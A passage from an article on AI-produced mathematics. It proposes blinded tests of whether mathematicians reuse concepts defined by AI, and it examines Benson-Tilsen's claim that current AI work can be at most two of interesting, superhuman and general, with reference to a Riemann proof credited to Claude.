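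Mathematicians could test the original prediction more directly by tracking the use of concepts that AI defines. They could collect new concepts from AI-written and human-written papers of the same month, hide their sources, and ask specialists which ones they would use. Two years later they could count how many of the concepts had appeared in work on unrelated problems. If AI's concepts did about as well as people's, the prediction would have failed. If mathematicians kept using AI's theorems but almost none of its concepts, Benson-Tilsen would have good evidence for his view.

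The two groups of papers would be difficult to separate. Quanta reports that about half of new mathematics papers disclose some contribution from AI, and that the true share is probably much higher. Hexagon, a new website for mathematical papers, would help because it asks contributors how much of the text an AI wrote and how much of it they understand.

Benson-Tilsen also made a bolder claim in the dialogue that is easier to check. He wrote that any performance by current AI could have at most two of three qualities: being interesting (new and useful), superhuman, or general (reflecting understanding the system can apply in other areas). The Riemann proof is interesting and superhuman, so on this view Claude should be unable to apply its central idea to a distant problem unless a person points out the connection. Alpöge expects the method to prove the Extended Riemann Hypothesis too, but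 that problem is closely related to the original. Unprompted use of the same idea in another branch of mathematics would be strong evidence against the claim.
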